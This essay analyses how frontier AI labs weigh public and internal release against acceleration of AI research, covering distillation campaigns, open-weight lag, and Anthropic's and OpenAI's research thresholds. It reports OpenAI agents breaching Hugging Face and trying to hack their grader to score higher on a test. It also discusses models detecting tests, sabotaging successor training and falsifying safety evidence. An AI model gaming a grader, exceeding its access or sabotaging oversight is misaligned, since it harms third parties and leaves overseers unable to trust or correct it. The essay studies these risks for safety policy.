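# Releasing frontier AI models safely without speeding up dangerous AI research

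## Why a safe release can still do harm

Frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They have developed tests and protections against people using a model for a cyberattack or a weapon, and against the model itself going wrong. But deploying a model can also speed up the development of the next, more capable one, at a rival company or inside the lab itself, and these protections do little to prevent that. A model that never hurts anyone could still leave the world less safe if its release hastened systems that nobody yet knows how to control. A lab could also create this risk without a public release, by using the model daily to build a stronger one.

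### From training run to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers make a frontier AI model. They first collect and clean data. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, from which it learns a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they make the model useful by training it further on selected examples and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. They alternate between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Then they connect the model to other software, such as a chat interface and filters for harmful content, and deploy the system. In practice the stages overlap. Developing a leading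 system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

A lab can deploy an AI system internally or release it publicly. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. Public release makes it available outside the lab, whether to everyone or only to selected customers. Stix and colleagues, most of them at the evaluation group Apollo Research, expected the most advanced systems to be used first inside the labs, with AI research among the most valuable uses, and thought some might only ever be used there. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) described labs as increasingly relying on highly capable models for their own engineering and research.

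A lab can hold a model back at several points, and the later it does so, the more it has already spent. It can delay pre-training. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had done this with a recent model to allow for more security. It can stop before post-training, which adds many of the abilities that make a model useful and some that make it dangerous. It can keep the finished model from its own staff until testers are satisfied, and it can withhold or limit the public release. After release, a lab can still tighten the filters or cut off a customer if it runs the model on its own servers, but it cannot recall published weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model).

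Developers base these decisions partly on tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model that Anthropic released in September. The card discusses biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research (AI models designing, training and testing new ones) and alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend). Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with basic technical training to make a known weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. It also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", after incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain. But the *International AI Safety Report* notes that performance in tests does not reliably predict performance in use, and that models now more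 often distinguish a test from real deployment, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

How a lab responds to the results depends on its safety framework, a published policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger precautions apply. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. Many of the precautions are safeguards, measures that make harm from a model less likely, such as refusals, filters, access limits, monitoring and security against theft. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the ability to give significant help with chemical or biological weapons to people with, say, an undergraduate science degree. For models at that level, Anthropic plans measures including automatic classifiers that screen conversations, exemptions for trusted users, rewards for outsiders who find ways past the classifiers, and controls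 against theft of the weights. The policy, which is voluntary, also has a threshold for models that can do AI research.

### Direct harm and acceleration risk

Direct harm comes from the deployed model, through either misuse or misbehaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced a model launched in June, says that without safeguards, people could misuse the model's cybersecurity skills to cause serious damage. Misbehaviour is when a model does something harmful that no user asked for.

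AI models can misbehave before they are released. In mid-2026 AI agents at OpenAI, models that pursue a goal with software tools and little supervision, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), they were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test, and the breach led OpenAI to pause training for a time. Mills attributes the attack to unreleased models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, adds that the agents also tried to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same degree of misalignment might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

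Acceleration risk is the risk that deploying a model makes dangerous AI arrive sooner or makes developers less careful. OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card* used the term for the danger that racing between developers would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring more powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gave this risk as one reason it spent six months on safety research and testing before launching GPT-4. It also asked forecasters how different launch plans would change the risk.

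Deployment can speed up research through several channels:

- It shows rivals what is possible, and so which lines of work are worth their money.
- It supplies outputs to learn from, through distillation: training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the other's abilities.
- It brings in revenue, which helps to pay for the computing power that the next model needs.
- It gives researchers a better tool for building AI.
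- It puts pressure on schedules, because a competitor with an older product on the market has a reason to cut its testing short.

Withholding a model closes only some of these channels. Distillation requires the model's outputs, so a lab can mostly prevent it by sharing none. The *International AI Safety Report* describes cases in which researchers needed as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model to train another highly capable one. Distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward, because the student model needs an existing teacher, but it spreads advanced abilities to developers who could not have afforded to create them. A lab can still show rivals what is possible through publicity alone. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years, and every competitor could draw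 conclusions about what Anthropic had.

A better model can change the pace of a lab's work before any customer sees it. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Claude writes more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merges into its systems, and the company's engineers ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did a few years ago. OpenAI said that its experiments per researcher reached a record in mid-August 2026 (Fortune, 2026). But a person still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents between four and eight hours, and people still chose the research priorities. Progress also does not speed up in proportion to the amount of code or the number of experiments.

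### Four choices for one dangerous model

Suppose a lab finishes a model that finds and exploits software flaws better than most professionals can. Its filters stop most attempts at misuse, but testers keep finding ways around them. The model is also the best assistant the lab's researchers have ever had, and they could use it to finish the next model months earlier. The lab can release the model, keep it for internal use only, or withhold it and restrict internal use too. If it had foreseen all this in time, it could also have chosen not to train the model.

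| Choice | Harm it reduces | Harm it may increase |
|---|---|---|
| Release it | Dangers that grow in secret; attacks that defenders could stop with the model's help | Misuse by the public; faster progress at rival labs and at home |
| Keep it for internal use | Public misuse; copying by rivals | Unseen acceleration inside the lab; misbehaviour or insider misuse that no outsider can check |
| Restrict internal use too | Acceleration inside the lab; chances for the model to do damage there | Slower safety research and weaker defences; more influence for less careful rivals |
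| Do not train it | All harm from this model, theft included | The same losses, with no model of this strength to study |

In November 2026, people inside Anthropic and OpenAI were divided over something close to this case. More than two dozen people told Mills that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Insiders were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use, and some wanted to stop training new ones. The sources are anonymous and their fears don't measure the risk, but they are among the few people who have seen these models at work.

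*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several intermediate forms of release, including gradual release, gated access and hosting by the developer. Anthropic's June launch combined two of these: everyone could use Fable 5, which passed queries on some sensitive topics to a weaker model, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. The company kept the arrangement in November and let organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research apply for the less restricted version, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). In the example, this would give defenders a head start over attackers. It would do much less to keep AI research from speeding up, because filters for cyberattacks and biology leave a model's general coding ability in place, and much of AI research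 is coding.

"Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," the Anthropic spokesperson said, disputing what looks from outside like the most cautious choice. A model used inside a lab can reach things that no customer can. Anthropic's own policy says that sabotage by an AI system is, in the near term, most relevant inside major AI companies, where the system could tamper with the training of its successors and with the evidence people use to judge their safety. Outsiders would have trouble noticing this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that public use exposes a model's faults, which companies often then fix, whereas internal deployment has no such check. Labs may also keep models back for commercial reasons. Stix and colleagues argue that automating AI research lets whoever is ahead pull further ahead, so labs may come to release less in order to win. Outsiders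 can't easily tell whether a lab is withholding a model out of caution or for advantage.

If the lab also restricts internal use, it deliberately gives up using the model to build the next one faster. It may also lose the model's help in finding flaws in software or in the lab's own safety methods. It could allow only those uses, but safety research is often hard to distinguish from capability research. The weights could still be stolen, and a thief would not be bound by the lab's rules.

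Not training the model avoids even that, but it doesn't stop the other labs. In its scaling policy, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a convenient argument for a company that wants to keep going, and any of its competitors could make it too. It also depends on how far behind the competitors are and whether they would follow an example. Anthropic wrote in July 2026 that the situation had not yet arisen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) concedes that a leading lab can pull others towards better practices, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He still considers a general pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

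### Why faster research is not bad in itself

Faster AI progress also has benefits, which makes the lab's choice harder. Amodei expects AI to be able to cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years. If he is right, each year of delay harms people who could have been cured. Better models also help with safety. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, calls the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly, but he warns against using it to excuse recklessness. Progress has given safety researchers better models to study, too. The models of 2023 could barely act on their own or deceive anyone, and Amodei compares studying their alignment to doing human psychology on bacteria.

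AI capability may grow faster than the means to control it. Amodei most fears that this will happen through recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI helps build a more capable one. In September 2026 he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly for this reason. But Anthropic's system card of the same month rates the risk from automated AI research as low and describes the new model's effect on the company's research as in line with current trends. Both accounts could be true if the trend is steep enough. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that Pachocki believed no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

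Speeding up safety research as much as capability research would not be enough. If a new model doubled the pace of both, legislators, outside auditors and the people who patch hospital computers would still work at their old speed, with half the time before the next model arrived. This is part of the case for pacing, which means deliberately slowing, but not stopping, the growth of capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar point after the Hugging Face breach, saying that AI companies might have to pace development to give society time to harden itself against what the new models can do.

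## Estimating how far a public release speeds up other developers

Before a lab can weigh faster progress against the benefits of a release, it needs to estimate how much faster progress would be. It can choose a rival and a level of ability, such as matching the new model on a set of tests, and estimate when the rival would reach that level with and without the release. The acceleration is the difference between the two dates. Nobody can measure this difference directly, even years later, because the lab either releases the model or doesn't, and only one of the two dates can be observed.

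A lab can still make a disciplined guess by asking forecasters for both dates and choosing indicators that anyone can check afterwards, such as rivals' launch dates, their spending on chips and how long they test a model before launch. Testing time belongs on the list because acceleration risk includes the risk that rivals become careless. A rival that keeps to its launch date but halves its testing has become more dangerous, and launch dates alone would not show this.

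### OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-4

OpenAI tried something like this before it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. The final system card, part of the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), briefly describes the exercise. OpenAI recruited forecasters for their records in forecasting competitions and asked them how changes to the launch, including its timing, publicity and form of commercialisation, might affect concrete indicators of acceleration. The forecasters predicted that several changes would reduce acceleration, including waiting another six months and publicising GPT-4 more quietly than GPT-3.

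The account leaves out the indicators, anything the forecasters concluded about commercialisation, and the size of the predicted effects, so a reader can't tell how much they expected a six-month delay to slow rivals. OpenAI had already spent six months on safety work and did not delay the release further. Recent launches had also led it to doubt that quiet publicity helps much when people can easily try a new ability for themselves. OpenAI did not name those launches, but ChatGPT, then three and a half months old, is the obvious candidate.

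In a separate analysis of other countries, OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 would most likely affect international stability by raising demand abroad for competing products. It also listed conditions that could intensify the acceleration, including government innovation policies and scientists sharing unwritten know-how. OpenAI called its forecasting method experimental and said it was working on more reliable estimates. No lab appears to have published a comparable forecast since. Even with a well-run forecast, a lab could check only the predictions for the launch it chose, not those for the launches it rejected.

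### What ChatGPT changed

The events of 2022 are the closest thing to a test case. Anthropic says it had an early version of Claude that spring and chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November. Google's management declared a "code red", set up a fast track for reviewing AI products, and announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. Anthropic released Claude that March. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues) reports that commentators in China asked why such breakthroughs were not happening there, and that Chinese labs scrambled to develop and release their own models.

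Little of this was a response to new technology. OpenAI had built ChatGPT on GPT-3.5, a model its customers were already using, and had presented it as a modest research preview. Competitors could have learned most of what the model could do months earlier, but they had not seen how many people would want it as a free chatbot. A lab that estimated the acceleration by comparing ChatGPT's test scores with those of models already on sale would have predicted almost none.

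The evidence that ChatGPT changed rivals' schedules is strong. Estimating the change in months is much harder, partly because other things happened at the same time. The United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, a month before the launch, which gave Chinese developers a separate reason to hurry. Meinhardt and colleagues treat the two events as a double shock.

Another difficulty is that something else might have set off the same rush. OpenAI had been preparing GPT-4 for launch since early August 2022. If it had never released ChatGPT, GPT-4 might have set off a similar rush in the spring of 2023, so ChatGPT may have brought the rush forward by only about four months. By the same reasoning, Anthropic can have delayed the rush only by a limited time when it held Claude back. If it had released Claude in the spring of 2022, the rush might have begun half a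 year sooner, or a little more. Claude's release might also not have set off a rush at all, since nobody knows whether the public would have taken to that version.

It is also unclear what the rush sped up. A company that hurries a chatbot to market may take researchers away from longer-term work, which would temporarily slow the development of more capable models. Later, the chatbot's revenue and the investors it attracts can pay for much larger training runs. Launch dates can show within weeks that products are coming out faster, but the effect on the development of more capable models may take years to appear.

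### Distillation

Distillation leaves clearer traces, because the rival has to send large numbers of prompts to the lab's own product. The rival can train its own model on the answers, and can also have the lab's model grade that model's work and use the grades as rewards in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes campaigns by three Chinese labs that made more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax was responsible for over 13 million exchanges, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. The labs targeted Claude's coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so they went through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. One reseller ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

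One episode comes close to showing the effect of a release. Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign to copy its existing one, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model. If Anthropic had held it back, MiniMax would presumably have gone on copying the old one. But Anthropic could see only the requests, not how much they improved MiniMax's next model or how much sooner it was ready.

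The campaigns have since grown. In September 2026 Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). Most of the copying targeted models below Anthropic's top tier. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, mentions only one distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model. Anthropic had also written to US lawmakers about Alibaba, warning, according to Lawfare, that Chinese companies could sooner match the hacking ability of Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model.

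The NSA, CISA and FBI go further in a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns (2026). They call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and say it significantly shortens their timelines, though the summary of their findings doesn't give a number of months. They also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Moonshot unveiled K3 on 17 July. If the agencies are right, Moonshot used Fable 5's data in a competing model and unveiled it little more than five weeks after Fable 5's launch.

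Even so, K3 did not catch up with Fable 5. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) dates each model's score by the first closed model to reach it. By that measure, K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published the weights, which it had planned to do by 27 July, when Fable 5 was about seven weeks old. Five weeks of copying can improve the last stages of training, but the rival still needs a strong model to start with.

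These accounts need some caution. Anthropic supports controls on chip exports, and its argument that Chinese labs' progress depends in significant part on American models would mean that the controls work better than they seem to. The agencies also list Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but Anthropic didn't release it until the end of September 2025. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quotes Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime. Tian calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and notes that the whole industry uses distillation. Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate. The dispute is mainly about permission, which doesn't affect how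 much time distillation saves.

A lab could estimate how much time a rival saved by training on its model's outputs if it repeated the process itself. It would train two copies of a smaller model, give only one of them as many outputs as the rival had taken, and measure how much more training the other needed to reach the same scores. The result would still depend on guesses about the rival's chips and methods, but it would measure training effort, which is easier to convert into months than the number of exchanges the rival collected.

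### The lag between closed and open-weight models

Several researchers measure how long it takes for a model with open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, to match the best closed model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, the research group Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, up from three between January 2023 and October 2025. It rises to six months if the open model has to score strictly higher than the closed one.

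Raschka's method gives a separate figure for each model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and its lag had grown to 93 days only because 29 more days had passed. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release.

The estimated lag also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* puts it at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers tune their models more aggressively to the public tests. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months as of October 2026.

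| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability, 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter test) |
| Epoch AI | Hacking ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public tests | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private tests | 8–10 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | 64 days |
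| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, at release | 175 days |

Forecasts that extend such figures into the future can be wrong. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* used the same kind of comparison to predict the day an open-weight model would catch up with the frontier. On that day, Raschka found that the leading open-weight model was three months behind.

A lab weighing a release can use the lag as a rough warning time. If it releases a model that can find and exploit software flaws, defenders may have about half a year before anyone can download a similar model and strip out its protections. But the lag doesn't measure how much a release speeds up other developers. A steady gap of four months could mean that followers depend on the leaders' releases and would fall far behind without them. It could equally mean that they progress independently at the same speed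 from a later start. The researchers also count from the day a closed model becomes public, and both Epoch AI and Raschka point out that labs may have had better models in private before then. If a lab held back a finished model for three months, the lag would look shorter even though no rival had worked faster.

### A rival six months behind

In a hypothetical case, a lab finishes a model on 1 January and considers delaying its release until 1 April. A rival working alone would match the model on 1 July. If the lab releases it immediately, the rival learns enough from it to save two months and catches up on 1 May.

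The effect of waiting depends on how the release helps the rival. It might speed up the rest of the rival's work, for example by showing which lines of research are worth pursuing. To finish six months of work in four, the rival must work one and a half times as fast. If the lab waits until 1 April to release, the rival has three months of work left, which takes two at the higher speed, so it catches up on 1 June. If the lab waits *d* months, the rival catches up *d* + (6 − *d*)/1.5 = 4 + *d*/3 months after 1 January, so each month of delay holds the rival back by about ten days.

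Alternatively, the release might save the rival a fixed amount of work, for example by supplying training data that the rival would otherwise have spent two months producing. On 1 April the rival has three months of work left. The release removes two of them, so the rival catches up on 1 May, the same date as if the lab had not waited. Only a delay of more than four months would slow the rival down.

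| | Release on 1 January | Release on 1 April | No release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival catches up, if the release speeds up its work | 1 May | 1 June | 1 July |
| Rival catches up, if the release saves it two months of work | 1 May | 1 May | 1 July |
| Extra time for the lab's safety work | None | 3 months | Not applicable |

Distillation is probably closer to the fixed saving, since MiniMax needed only a day to switch to a new model. Knowing what is possible is more like a change of speed, because the earlier a rival learns this, the more dead ends it avoids. Publicity alone can spread that knowledge, so a lab that announces a model in January and releases it in April delays only the benefits that require access.

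In both versions, the lab gains three months to test the model and repair its safeguards, and misuse by the lab's customers starts three months later. The rival and the lab both continue their own work during the delay. If the lab's researchers use the model in that time, its next model may arrive no later than it would have without the delay. A third company could also release an equally good model in February, and the rival would then use that one for help instead.

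Waiting also gives people who defend computer systems less time to prepare. They would have four months between first seeing the model and facing the rival's copy if the lab released it in January, but only one or two if it waited until April. The lab can avoid this by giving defenders early access, a form of staged release.

### Would rivals have got there anyway?

In the example, the rival catches up by July whatever the lab does, but it catches up two months earlier if the lab releases in January. Acceleration risk concerns those two months. Labs and their supporters often respond to worries about acceleration by saying that rivals would have reached the same point without them, but this answers the concern only if the rivals would have got there at about the same time.

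The behaviour of the Chinese labs suggests that they, at least, do not believe they would soon make the same discoveries on their own. Alibaba probably would not have used 151 million exchanges to learn things it was about to discover anyway. It may have been saving money more than time, but the two are closely related for a company short of chips. Some followers are very short of chips. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis that gives the United States 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent. Companies with so much less computing power still stay within months of the frontier, which could be due to more efficient methods, to borrowing from the leaders or to both.

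Other evidence suggests that copying is not the main reason followers have kept up. If it were, the lag should have shrunk as copying grew. Anthropic's count of exchanges rose about tenfold between its two reports of 2026, yet Epoch AI's estimate of the lag had risen from three months to four by May. Raschka's latest figures are also no lower than the 71 days he gives for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, apart from Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day of its release. Distillation has not closed the gap, though it may have kept it from widening. Anthropic notes that copying on this scale itself requires advanced chips, so a rival cannot simply use it in place of computing power.

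The objection is strongest when a similar model is already on the market. The US agencies say that Chinese companies copied from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, which come from four American developers. If Anthropic had withheld one version of Claude, the companies could have sent more prompts to OpenAI, and their work might have been delayed by only days. When a model has no public equivalent, other developers have nothing else like it to copy, so releasing it could give away most of the lab's lead. A lab could therefore begin its estimate by asking how close the best public model comes to its own, and how soon another developer is likely to close the gap.

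The objection can hold for each lab separately and still fail for all of them together. If four labs have equally good models and each releases its own because the other three will, no single release speeds up the followers by much, but the four together may speed them up by months. Any policy based on marginal risk, the risk that one lab's model adds to the risk from models that others have already released, has this problem. It is also a reason to estimate the effect of all the leading labs waiting, as well as of one lab waiting alone. As far as OpenAI's account shows, its forecasters considered only OpenAI's own launch.

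## What safety frameworks require of models that can do AI research

A lab can fully comply with its safety framework without estimating how much a release would help its rivals. In their frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind treat the acceleration of AI research as something that happens inside the lab. They set thresholds for models that can take over AI research or greatly speed it up, and they mostly promise to secure and monitor models that reach those thresholds. OpenAI also promises to halt development, but only at a capability level that none of its released models has reached.

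### Anthropic's two tests

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has a threshold for models that can fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams. In principle the threshold covers any field in which fast progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now Anthropic tests only for AI research, which probably suits current models best and is easier to assess.

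A model reaches the threshold if it passes either of two tests. To pass the replacement test, it must be able to do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what they cost. If the staff cost $1 billion a year (an invented figure), a model that could do everything they do for $5 billion a year would pass. A model that did nine-tenths of the work but left people to choose the research priorities would fail this test at any price.

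The doubling test could still apply to that model, because it measures the pace of progress and not who does the work. For the test to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect overall AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate. For the normal rate, it uses both the pace it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, not extra staff or chips, must plausibly account for much of the doubling. The trend must also look likely to accelerate progress further if it continues.

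The test compares the pace of progress with that of the years before AI did much of the work. Anthropic therefore cannot dismiss fast progress as on trend if AI produced the trend, and its September finding that a new model's effect on research was in line with current trends doesn't settle the matter.

### From ninefold to 81-fold

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a lab in a normal year uses three times as much computing power as the year before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, and because the gains multiply, the result is a 9 × 9 = 81-fold increase.

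This is a demanding test. Chips take time to buy and install, so suppose the lab's computing power still grows only threefold in a year. Doubling overall progress requires an 81-fold gain, so its algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient in that year. At the old pace of threefold a year, that would have taken three years. Automated research would therefore have to triple the speed at which algorithms improve to double overall progress on its own. Making every researcher twice as productive could fall well short of that. Anthropic warns that doubling research effort does not necessarily double progress.

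In July Anthropic also said it would not consider the threshold crossed if AI tools sped up research a great deal while something else, such as a chip shortage, slowed it down by as much, because the trend might simply continue without accelerating. Suppose progress had been ninefold a year and would have fallen to threefold, but the tools kept it at ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate, since 3 × 3 = 9, but the lab would be moving no faster than before. Anthropic's position is reasonable if the danger lies in speeding up. However, half of a lab's progress could then come from its own models without the lab reaching the threshold, and progress could jump if the shortage ended.

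Anthropic admits that the threshold has been difficult to define precisely, and has reworded it twice since February. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that readers had taken an earlier wording to mean either doubled progress or doubled productivity, and that the intended meaning was doubled progress.

The older policy also had an earlier warning threshold, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy with one that has no threshold for entry-level research. Anthropic had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model reached the old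 threshold. That weakens the suspicion that it dropped the threshold because its models were about to reach it. The current policy also has a separate threshold for models that a company relies on heavily and that could plausibly carry out sabotage, which a model can reach long before it replaces any researchers. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier thresholds for automated research, with lighter requirements.

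### What Anthropic plans and what it recommends

Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself, whatever its competitors do, from what it recommends to the whole industry and says it cannot promise to do alone. For automated AI research, it plans to:

- finish several ambitious research projects on protecting models against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for security threats, suspicious behaviour by staff or models, and training that departs from its published principles for Claude;
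- test Claude's alignment systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings;
- become better at finding ways past its own safeguards than all the outsiders in its bounty programmes together;
- publish the state of all this, with a review by at least one outside party.

Under its recommendations to the industry, a developer should make a strong argument that using or stealing the model would not make anyone, including a team backed by a leading state, significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thinks this would probably require security at about the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. The developer should make a similar argument about malicious insiders, including its own chief executive. It should also argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own. For this last argument, Anthropic wants very high standards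 of evidence, because by this stage the models might be doing much of the research behind the risk assessment and might be able to falsify it.

A lab could complete every item in Anthropic's plan and still be unable to make these arguments. For example, logs can show that nobody has yet caught a model sabotaging its successor, but this doesn't show that the model is unlikely to do it. Anthropic's current policy would still allow it to continue, except in certain situations that depend on its competitors. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic had earlier committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place. Slower research isn't a goal of either the plan or the recommendations, although a developer that took the recommendations seriously might have to wait until it could meet them.

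### Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap

The policy mainly requires Anthropic to report publicly on the risks of its models. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on all its released models and any internal models that pose significantly more risk from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research qualifies. For each danger, the company has to assess the risk that remains after its safeguards and discuss whether it has crossed a threshold. It also has to explain whether the benefits justify the risks.

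If Anthropic determines that a model it already uses internally poses significantly more risk of these kinds than any it has analysed publicly, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start at that determination, however long the model has been in use, so a model could help build its successor for a month or more before anyone outside the company learned of the risk.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. The board and the trust must both approve only if the case for going ahead rests largely on marginal risk.

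At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report. The policy guarantees an outside review only if a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't properly judge its conclusions. The trust can also request one. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they can publish their disagreements. But Anthropic can send them the report up to a week after it goes to the board, and they have 30 days to comment, so the executives may decide long before the review arrives. Anthropic says it will try to finish outside reviews before the board's own.

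The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic calls them public goals on which it will grade itself, "not hard commitments", and says it will strive not to weaken a goal simply because it can't meet it. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two goals. It had completed an internal report on how changes to its data retention could improve its safeguards, and it had launched its security research projects. Launching a project is a modest achievement, and Anthropic has since set more detailed goals for the projects.

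### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for what the company calls AI self-improvement. A model is at the High level if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, relative to 2024. It is at the Critical level if it can fully automate AI research. OpenAI would recognise this either by an AI agent that outperforms human research scientists or by several months in which a generation's worth of improvement, such as the step from its model o1 to o3, takes a fifth as long as it did in 2024 (four weeks, for example).

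OpenAI's threshold of a fifth of the time means five times the speed, while Anthropic's test requires only twice the speed. At the ninefold yearly gain in Anthropic's example, five normal years of progress in one would be a gain of about 59,000-fold (9 × 9 × 9 × 9 × 9), compared with 81-fold for two years. The comparison is rough because the companies use different baselines and measure different things, but OpenAI's threshold for speed is far higher.

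*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of the Critical level, objects that about three years of progress could accumulate before that level applied. That is right if "several months" means about seven, since seven months at five times the old speed cover 35 months of progress. OpenAI could act earlier if it had a way to recognise a superhuman research agent. The table of contents of its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) lists tests for the Critical level in biology and cybersecurity, but only tests for High in self-improvement. The critique adds that OpenAI does not define a generation of improvement, and that self-improvement was the only category without an outside evaluator in the system card for an earlier model, GPT-5.5. It proposes the simpler rule that OpenAI should halt when an independent body finds, using the evaluation group METR's measure, that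 a model succeeds half the time on tasks that take people two months.

For a model at High, the only specific requirement OpenAI lists under self-improvement is security controls of a matching standard, mainly to prevent theft of the model. Under cybersecurity at the same level, it also requires safeguards against misuse before an external release and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment. A model that was good at research but poor at hacking could be exempt from some of these requirements, but probably not all, because OpenAI also proposes a report on misalignment safeguards for any model that reaches High or Critical in any category.

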